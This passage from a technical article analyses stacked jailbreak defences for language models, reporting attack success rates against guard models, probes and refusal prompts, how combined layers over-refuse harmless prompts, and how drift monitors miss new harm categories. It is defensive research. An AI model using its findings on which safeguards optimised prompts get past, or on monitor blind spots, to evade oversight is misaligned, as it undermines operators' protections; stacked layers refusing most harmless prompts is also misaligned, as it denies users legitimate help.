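The baseline was also much less stable on Llama-2, where only about 15% of requests succeeded without a safeguard. The correlations between runs were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. After two runs, the baseline was 0.50 and no pair exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. The third run lowered the baseline to a mean of 0.30, and eight pairs then exceeded it. The comparison is therefore inconclusive for Llama-2.

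Yang cites this study for φ values of 0.30 to 0.75 and says that pairs of model judges have similar correlations. The range appears to come from an earlier version, since the values for the 15 pairs in the revised study range from 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that an earlier version used the same random choices to test different safeguards, which can make two tests nearly identical and inflate their correlation.

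The similarity is weak evidence even with the correct range. Yang's φ measures correlation between misses on the same actions, whereas the cited range is for separate tests that would correlate at about 0.62 with no safeguard. Yang also took the 0.30 limit for one equivalence test from the bottom of the old range. That test had already failed its own control, so the revision doesn't change Yang's conclusions about rules and judges.

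### Can the grades be trusted?

The grader also added noise. When it judged the same text twice, its verdicts on whether the response was harmful differed 4.7% of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore had it judge each response five times and used the majority verdict. It also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second grader found 167 of those harmful. Counting all 240 as safe would have made most of the safeguards look 7 to 9 percentage points better.

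One of the researchers then labelled 618 responses, chosen mostly because the grader had graded them inconsistently or given no grade. The researcher labelled 494 of them harmful, compared with 402 under the automatic grades. Using the human labels lowered the baseline from 0.62 to 0.59, and no pair was above it. The finding about pairs therefore doesn't depend on the grader, but small differences between the weaker safeguards might.

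### The same prompts for every safeguard

To measure prompt-level overlap, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts, 100 from each of the seven safeguards' tests and 100 from the test with no safeguard, and ran them all through every safeguard. On Vicuna, the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of the prompts and passed on whatever the model answered. Each therefore had a φ of 1.00 with the other and with the unprotected model. The φ between the two safeguards reflects their failure to block anything, rather than the identical weaknesses that a value of 1.00 would normally indicate.

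The guard model blocked 786 of the 800 prompts, the middle-layer probe blocked 30, and the token-anomaly statistic blocked 7. A pairwise φ can't distinguish two filters that share a weakness from two filters that do nothing, so the researchers recommend always running the unprotected model on the same prompts.

That comparison also shows whether the prompts a filter blocks would have done any harm. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of them would have failed anyway, so its φ with the unprotected model was still 0.97. The token-anomaly statistic would look worse to an operator who counted blocked prompts, because it blocked only 295. But many of those would have succeeded, and its φ was 0.52.

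Separate tests can even make a safeguard look harmful. On Llama-2, 50% of requests succeeded with the perturbation aggregator in place and 15% succeeded with no safeguard. When both setups received the same prompts from the aggregator's test, the rates were 53% and 42%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the original gap arose because the aggregator's test used prompts that were also more effective against the unprotected model. These comparisons on shared prompts were run only once, so it is unknown how much the results would vary.

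### What gets past the assembled layers

Alotaibi and Ahmed next tested complete systems, with prompts optimised against all the layers at once. They used the share of requests that had succeeded against every layer in the separate tests as a prediction, and compared the results with it.

| Layers around Vicuna | Best single layer | Predicted | Assembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |
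| Six, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and aggregator | 65% | 59% | 66% |

Without the guard model, six layers together let through 57.3% of requests, compared with 64.7% for the best of them alone. That is an improvement of about 7 percentage points, while the predicted rate of 47.3% implied about 17. The multiplication rule was much less accurate, since the product of the six separate rates is 14%. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member.

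The seven-layer system let through about 2% of requests. That low rate was due almost entirely to the guard model, which let through 3% on its own, and the test couldn't distinguish the two rates. On Llama-2, no request got past all seven layers in 300 attempts, though a longer search might have found one that did. Without the guard model, 6.3% succeeded, whereas the predicted rate was 1.3% and the best single layer let through 5.3%.

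On harmful requests, random variation between searches could produce much of the gap between prediction and result that Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to interactions between the layers. Two runs against an unprotected Vicuna each succeed on 74% of requests, but both succeed on only about 67%. Combining separate tests therefore predicts a 7-point improvement even with no layers to interact. The gaps for the four pairs were 7 to 9 points. With six separate tests, there are more chances for one to fail on a request where a new search would succeed, so the prediction falls further. The results are a good reason not to rely on the prediction, but weak evidence that the layers interfered with one another.

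### Harmless prompts that only the full system refuses

The evidence of interaction is much stronger for harmless prompts, because nobody searches for those and the results were the same in all three runs. For 60% of the matched harmless prompts, at least one of the seven safeguards refused when tested alone, so under the OR rule the full system should have refused 60%. It refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused on its own.

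If the safeguards' refusals had been independent, the figure would have been 81%. When the safeguards were tested separately, their false alarms overlapped, as a designer wants in an OR system, but combining the layers cancelled the benefit. Two of the layers do more than allow or block a prompt. The refusal prompt changes the model's instructions and the aggregator changes the text the model answers, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

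On 400 harmless prompts from another collection, the full system refused 398 (99.5%), compared with a predicted 90%. Vicuna alone refused 16% of them. On Llama-2, the full system refused every harmless prompt in both collections, but Llama-2 alone already refused half of the matched prompts and 88% of the others.

Without the guard model, the other six layers refused 82% of the matched prompts. Adding the guard model raised refusals to 83% and reduced successful harmful requests from 57% to 2%. The guard model alone refused 26% of the matched prompts. Adding the other six layers to it raised refusals to 83% but did not detectably reduce successful harmful requests.

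A carefully chosen stack can refuse fewer harmless prompts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) compared combinations of 15 defences and kept those that did the least damage to ordinary answers. The most protective of these used five guard models and a prompt-rewriting step. It cut attack success by an average of 97% on two older models, and by 96% and 100% on two newer small models. The newer models refused about 8% of 250 harmless prompts with this combination and none without added safeguards.

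Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well they worked against unprotected models, and acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at particular defences. They also measured each stage separately before combining the best ones, so they may have overlooked combinations of stages that work better together than alone.

### A second test reverses the ranking

The seven layers around Vicuna also cut the share of requests that succeeded from 74% to 2%, a reduction of about 97%. But this result comes from one method of optimising prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed retested the individual safeguards with a different method that examined about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. With this smaller search, the success rate against the unprotected model fell from 74% to 22%, while the rate against the guard model rose from 3% to 19%.

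The researchers note that 81% of attempts failed against the guard model in the second test, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all. The guard model had looked indispensable in the main test but made almost no difference here. The refusal prompt, which had done nothing in the main test, was the best safeguard and let through only 7% of attempts. A designer who kept only the guard model because of the main test would have discarded the layer that worked best in the second.

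The finding about pairs did hold in the second test. Runs without a safeguard had a mean correlation of 0.30, and only one of the 15 pairs exceeded it, by 0.03. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a measurement of diversity applies only to the set of safeguards, kind of opponent and model that were tested. They would treat diversity measured against a weak opponent as an upper limit.

Both of their models date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters, and each test used single prompts rather than conversations. Newer models and the filters around them could behave quite differently, but safeguards that stop almost everything are hard to compare this way because they leave too few misses. Luo and Han had the same problem with leading commercial models, where attacks almost never succeeded in trial runs.

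## How should a second layer be chosen and its threshold set?

The ranking of safeguards can reverse from one kind of attack to another. A designer adding a layer therefore needs a labelled set of the attacks it is meant to catch, and has to run every candidate and the existing detector on the same cases.

Suppose detector A is in place and misses 100 of 1,000 attacks. The designer can add B or C:

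| Candidate | Misses alone | A's misses that it also misses | A's misses that it catches | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 80 | 60 | 40 | 0.5% |
| C | 200 | 25 | 75 | 2% |

Under the OR rule, A and B together miss 60 attacks, while A and C together miss 25. C alone misses 200 attacks, two and a half times as many as B, but A catches 175 of them.

Littlewood and Strigini warn against simply taking the two best detectors from a ranking. They also criticise listing the attacks that each detector covers and choosing the pair with the longest combined list. Two detectors may both be listed as covering password guessing, yet each may catch it only half the time. The list would show no gap, but the pair would still miss a quarter of such attacks if their misses were independent.

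### A fair comparison uses equal false alarms

A's false-alarm rate is 1%. The combined rate is between 1% and 1.5% for A with B, and between 2% and 3% for A with C, depending on how much the false alarms overlap. On a million harmless events, B would add at most 5,000 false alarms to A's 10,000, and C would add between 10,000 and 20,000.

A detector can also catch more attacks if the designer lowers its threshold, so that it flags cases it is less sure of. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of programs that check code, points out that such a program can reach any detection rate by blocking more. It therefore quotes its auditor's 30% detection rate only beside the 16% false-alarm rate that came with it. A new layer should likewise have to beat a single detector with the same total false alarms. Suppose lowering A's threshold has these effects:

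| System | False-alarm rate | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| A now | 1% | 100 |
| A with B | 1% to 1.5% | 60 |
| A alone, lower threshold | 1.5% | 70 |
| A with C | 2% to 3% | 25 |
| A alone, lower threshold | 2% | 45 |
| A alone, lower threshold | 3% | 20 |

Adding B beats lowering A's threshold even if B shares none of A's false alarms. Adding C is better only if A and C mostly raise the same false alarms. If their false alarms are independent, their combined false-alarm rate is 2.98%. At that rate, A alone would miss about 20 attacks and the pair would miss 25, so the designer would do better to lower A's threshold than to add C. B alone should also be tested at a lower threshold, since it already misses fewer attacks than A at half the false-alarm rate.

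Lowering a threshold works only if the missed attacks score higher than most harmless cases. If A scores both the same, a lower threshold mainly adds false alarms, and the designer needs a different detector. A rule layer may have no threshold to lower.

### Setting thresholds within a budget

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) states the usual goal for one monitor as a constrained choice of threshold t:

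maximise the detection rate at t, subject to false-alarm rate at t ≤ α

where α is the false-alarm budget. This overall limit doesn't protect each group of users. If 90% of harmless prompts are ordinary chat with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and 10% are security questions with a rate of 5.5%, the overall rate is 1%. A stricter rule would cap the rate in the worst group, but the designer then needs enough labelled cases from every group to measure it.

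With several layers, the false-alarm budget has to apply to their combined decision. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, reports that seven detectors each set to a 10% false-alarm rate would together send 47% of actions to review. Setting each to 1.4% would keep the total below 10% regardless of how their false alarms overlapped, but would leave part of the budget unused if many did overlap. The benchmark therefore fits the threshold to the combined score.

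When two layers both have adjustable thresholds, the designer can move some of the budget from one to the other, as vision researchers did with the stages of their cascades. At the best pair of thresholds, a small increase in the budget catches the same number of additional attacks whichever layer receives it, counting only attacks that the other layer misses. The designer can find this pair by saving both layers' scores on the labelled cases and trying many combinations of thresholds.

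### Choosing layers one at a time

With 20 candidate detectors, there are 15,504 possible stacks of five. Greedy selection avoids testing them all. It starts with the detector that catches the most attacks, then repeatedly adds the one that catches the most of those still missed.

Greedy selection may not find the best stack. If A, B and C are available, it starts with B, which misses 80. Given the counts above, B and C could share from 0 to 45 misses. If they share 40, greedy selection adds C and stops at 40 joint misses, although A and C together would have left only 25.

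There is a limit to how badly it can do. Suppose the best possible stack of k detectors catches N attacks. At any step, those k detectors together catch everything that the greedy stack still lacks from the N, so at least one of them would supply 1/k of the shortfall. Greedy selection adds a detector at least as useful as that one. After k steps,

greedy catches ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] × N

This is 75% of N for two detectors and approaches 63% for large stacks. The argument depends on the OR rule, under which the number of new catches a detector adds never increases as the stack grows, so it doesn't apply to majority votes.

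The guarantee is weak for good detectors because A alone catches 900 attacks, which is already more than 75% of any possible total. The guarantee is more informative if A stays in place and the designer counts only A's 100 misses. If the best two additions would catch 96 of those, greedy selection catches at least 72, which could still leave 28 joint misses instead of 4.

Greedy selection by coverage also doesn't account for false alarms. Ranking layers by new catches per added false alarm can change the order. B adds 40 catches and raises the false-alarm rate by at most half a percentage point, which is at least 80 catches per point, while C adds between 37.5 and 75 per point. B therefore ranks first, but C may be the right choice if its false alarms stay within the allowed limit.

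*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) builds groups of language models greedily, at each step adding the model whose answers give the most new information about the correct answer. This criterion suits a system that weighs all the answers together. For an OR system, the number of remaining misses is a more direct measure.

Whatever the measure, the designer has to check the chosen stack on fresh cases, because the candidate that did best in a comparison probably owes some of its score to luck. Suppose 20 candidates would each catch half of A's misses in the long run. If their results vary independently, the best of them will appear to catch about 59 misses in a sample of 100, or nearly 8 in a sample of 10. The fresh test should also be large enough to include many of A's misses. In Yang's study, a rule pack with a lower miss rate added no coverage to the judges. Testing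 the rules alone could not have revealed this.

### Training a detector on another detector's misses

A designer may be able to train a suitable new layer instead of buying one. Viola and Jones trained each stage of their face detector on the false alarms of earlier stages, as an AND system requires. In an OR system, the new layer should instead learn to recognise the attacks that the existing detector misses.

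Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, trained layers of this kind for three guard models. They fitted two small probes to each guard model's activations. One estimated the probability that a "safe" verdict was wrong, and the other did the same for "unsafe" verdicts. The system reversed a verdict if this estimate was above one half.

| Guard model and test set | Share of its misses caught | Harmless items blocked before | Harmless items blocked after |
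|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 70% | 4.9% | 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 38% | 12.0% | 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 81% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 35% | 4.1% | 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 29% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 55% | 0.5% | 2.8% |

The probes can also release items that the guard model blocked, so this isn't an OR system. Those releases are how false alarms fell in three of the six combinations. The shares of misses caught don't account for harmful items released by mistake. A designer who wanted an OR system could keep only the probe that checks "safe" verdicts and accept more false alarms.

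The largest shares came from Beaver, whose false alarms also rose sharply, so a lower threshold might have achieved part of the gain. As a control, Sandoval and Topcu trained probes that used only the guard model's confidence score, which is roughly the information available to someone adjusting its threshold. These probes caught a smaller share of the misses than the activation probes in all 12 comparisons, by 9 to 49 percentage points. Both kinds of probe reversed verdicts at the same estimated probability of error. That doesn't ensure equal false-alarm rates, but the consistent gap suggests that the activations contained useful information that the score did not.

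A layer trained this way can overfit, partly because a good first detector leaves few misses to learn from, and a large share of them may be labelling errors. Suppose 10,000 training cases are labelled "harmful", but 100 of them are harmless. A detector that misses 2% of the 9,900 real attacks and correctly clears all 100 harmless cases will appear to have 298 misses. About a third of the new layer's examples would train it to raise false alarms.

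The new layer can also learn the labeller's biases. In Sandoval and Topcu's study, a language model supplied the labels for both training and the main scoring. When they scored the results against human labels instead, agreement fell in two of the six combinations, because the probes had shifted those verdicts towards the language model's labels.

Misses on cases the existing detector has never seen are a safer guide than misses on its training data. Models tend to make fewer mistakes on examples they have learned from, and those mistakes may not resemble the ones they make on new data. This could affect the error detector in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026), which is trained on the base model's output probabilities for that model's own training set.

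### Negative correlation learning

Another method trains several detectors at once and rewards them for differing. Liu and Yao introduced negative correlation learning for neural networks that predict a number and whose outputs the system averages. Reeve and Brown (2018), in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*, write its loss for one training example as

loss = average of (f_m − y)² − λ × average of (f_m − F)²

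where y is the right answer, f_m is the output of network m, and F is the average output. The left-hand average measures the networks' individual errors. The right-hand one measures how far their outputs spread, and subtracting it penalises agreement. λ sets the strength of this penalty.

Suppose the right answer is 1 and two networks both output 0.6. Their average squared error is 0.16 and their spread is zero. If they output 0.2 and 1.0 instead, their average output F is still 0.6, but the average squared error is 0.32 and the spread is 0.16. With λ at 0.5, the loss is 0.16 for the matching pair and 0.24 for the differing pair. With λ at 1, both losses are 0.16, because the formula reduces to (F − y)², which depends on the networks' outputs only through their average.

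That creates a loophole, because outputs of 10.6 and −9.4 also average 0.6 and have the same loss, although both networks are badly wrong. If λ is above 1, the networks can reduce the loss without limit by moving their outputs further apart. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, found that networks do drift into this false diversity when λ is close to 1. In their tests on tabular data at λ = 1, removing each network's constant bias typically eliminated about half of the apparent diversity.

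They also found that independent training gave higher accuracy than joint training (λ = 1) on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The difference was 4 to 14 percentage points across all eight network designs. For example, five small networks trained separately classified 68.1% of the test images correctly, compared with 62.7% for five trained jointly.

Moderate values of λ are more promising. In Reeve and Brown's experiments with groups of 100 small networks, the error on training data kept falling as λ rose to 1, but the error on new data typically fell at first and then rose sharply near 1. They proved for a simplified type of network that, if the data contain any noise, the best λ is always below 1. A designer should choose λ using data not used in training.

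The evidence that more varied networks help does not carry over easily to filters. *Robust Regression via Deep Negative Correlation Learning* (2019) argues that variety helps because the networks' errors can cancel when the system averages them. Errors don't cancel under the OR rule, where a network whose output was always far too high would flag everything. *Efficient Diversity-Driven Ensemble for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) says that the usual penalty terms don't suit classifiers. It describes AdaBoost.NC, a variant that instead puts information about correlated errors into the weights of the training examples. For an OR filter, training on recorded misses targets the joint miss rate more directly.

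### Which cases should a cascade defer?

In a deferral cascade, the designer also has to decide which cases go to the stage that uses more compute. Google's cascade for Gemini sends the judge the prompts that its probe is unsure about. This leaves the probe's confident errors in place and can waste calls on prompts that the judge would also get wrong.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, replace uncertainty with an estimate of how much the costlier stage would help. They define the delegation value of an input x with true label y as

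v(x, y) = P_expert(y | x) − P_probe(y | x)

where each P is the probability that a stage gives to the correct label. The expert is a large language model. The value is near 1 if the probe is wrong and the expert is right, negative if the expert would make things worse, and near zero if both make the same confident mistake. Nobody knows the true label of a new input, so an additional probe learns to predict v from the same activations. The system calls the expert when the prediction is above a threshold and then uses the expert's score in place of the probe's.

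In one example, the safety probe gave a question about damaging somebody's car a score of 0.00025. This was a confident miss, so a cascade based on uncertainty let the probe's decision stand. The delegation-value probe sent the question to the expert, which flagged it. In another example, the safety probe was unsure about a routine medical scan report but classified it correctly. The uncertainty rule sent the report to the expert, which wrongly flagged it, while the delegation-value probe let the safety probe's decision stand.

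### What the guarantee covers

Pona and colleagues set the threshold using a labelled calibration set. On part of the set, they discard any threshold if another one used less of the budget and was more accurate. They then test the remaining thresholds on the rest of the set, starting with the one that sends the fewest inputs to the second layer and stopping at the first failure. A threshold passes if the data give strong evidence that it would stay within the budget on future inputs. The system uses the most accurate threshold that passed.

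With about 555 calibration inputs, a budget of 20% and a confidence of 90%, a threshold can pass only if it sends on at most 98 of the inputs, or 17.7%. The limit is below 20% because the calibration sample may not be representative. In 500 random splits of the data with a budget of 30%, the full method exceeded the budget in 3% to 4% of trials, compared with the 10% permitted at this confidence level.

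This guarantee limits how often the system calls the expert, but it doesn't limit misses. The same procedure can instead certify a minimum accuracy. The certified thresholds fell short of their accuracy target in 4% to 6% of trials, compared with 41% to 47% for thresholds chosen only because they met the target on the calibration data. In some settings, the procedure usually couldn't certify any threshold. The accuracy guarantee also covers all inputs together, so it reveals little about misses when attacks are rare. The test sets had equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes inputs.

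A designer could apply the same kind of test to harmful calibration cases alone. Certifying a single threshold with 90% confidence would require the cascade to catch every one of 45 harmful cases for a miss rate below 5%, or every one of 230 for a miss rate below 1%.

Pona and colleagues tested the system on online harm, clinical notes, doctor–patient conversations and requests to use software tools. With a strong expert, it was up to 9 percentage points more accurate than routing by uncertainty. With an expert weaker than the safety probe, it was up to 19 points more accurate, partly because it left much of the budget unused when further calls would have made the results worse. Some of the compared systems combined the two stages' scores differently, but the advantage remained at low and moderate budgets when all of them used the same rule.

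In the basic version of the delegation-value probe, the rank correlation between predicted and true values was only 0.27 for the strong expert and 0.49 for the weak one. But a cascade doesn't need precise values, as long as delegation helps more on the inputs it sends to the expert than it would on those it keeps.

All the guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set, and they were not tested on changed traffic. With a budget of 20%, the system sent 37.7% of the online-harm inputs to the strong expert but only 6.9% of the clinical notes. If all the traffic came to resemble the online-harm set, the same threshold would use almost twice the budget. An operator would soon notice the extra calls but might not notice an increase in misses.

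### When to measure joint misses again

Any change that alters which cases a layer misses can make an old count of joint misses wrong, even if the layer's miss rate stays the same.

| Change | What to measure |
|---|---|
| A new threshold | Joint misses and combined false alarms, using saved scores if the layers still judge the same inputs |
| A new or retrained model in one layer, including an unannounced change by its vendor | That layer on all the labelled cases |
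| A new version of the protected model | Every probe that reads its activations, and the model's own refusals |
| A layer that changes the text for later layers | The assembled system |
| A new definition of harm | The labels first, then every layer |
| A different mix of known attacks | Nothing new, if joint rates by type are available to reweight |
| A new type of attack or harmless use | Every layer on labelled examples of the new type |

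If an update only adds rules to an OR system, and those rules don't interfere with the existing ones, it can't create a miss. The designer only needs to rerun the known joint misses, to see whether the new rules catch any, and the harmless cases, to count new false alarms. A layer trained on another detector's misses needs more attention, because an update to that detector may leave the layer specialising in attacks the detector now catches.

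Changes in traffic are harder to notice than changes in software. Sandoval and Topcu use their probes to detect them by tracking how often the estimated chance of error is high, which requires no new labels. When they gradually mixed in new categories of harm, the monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs. The median alarm came when the new category made up 11.5% of the traffic, by which point about 420 items of it would have arrived. The monitor also raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs with no new category.

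An alarm led to an audit and an attempt to retrain the probes. Retraining met the required standard in 79 of 100 cases, but the standard allowed the detection rate to fall by 5 percentage points, and detection improved in only 44 of the 79. When several new categories arrived one after another, the monitor treated each one as normal traffic after a successful repair. Two later categories, fraud and material harm, then caused no alarm. Without an alarm there was no audit, so there were no labels to show whether those items were getting through. Scheduled random audits of cleared cases avoid this gap.
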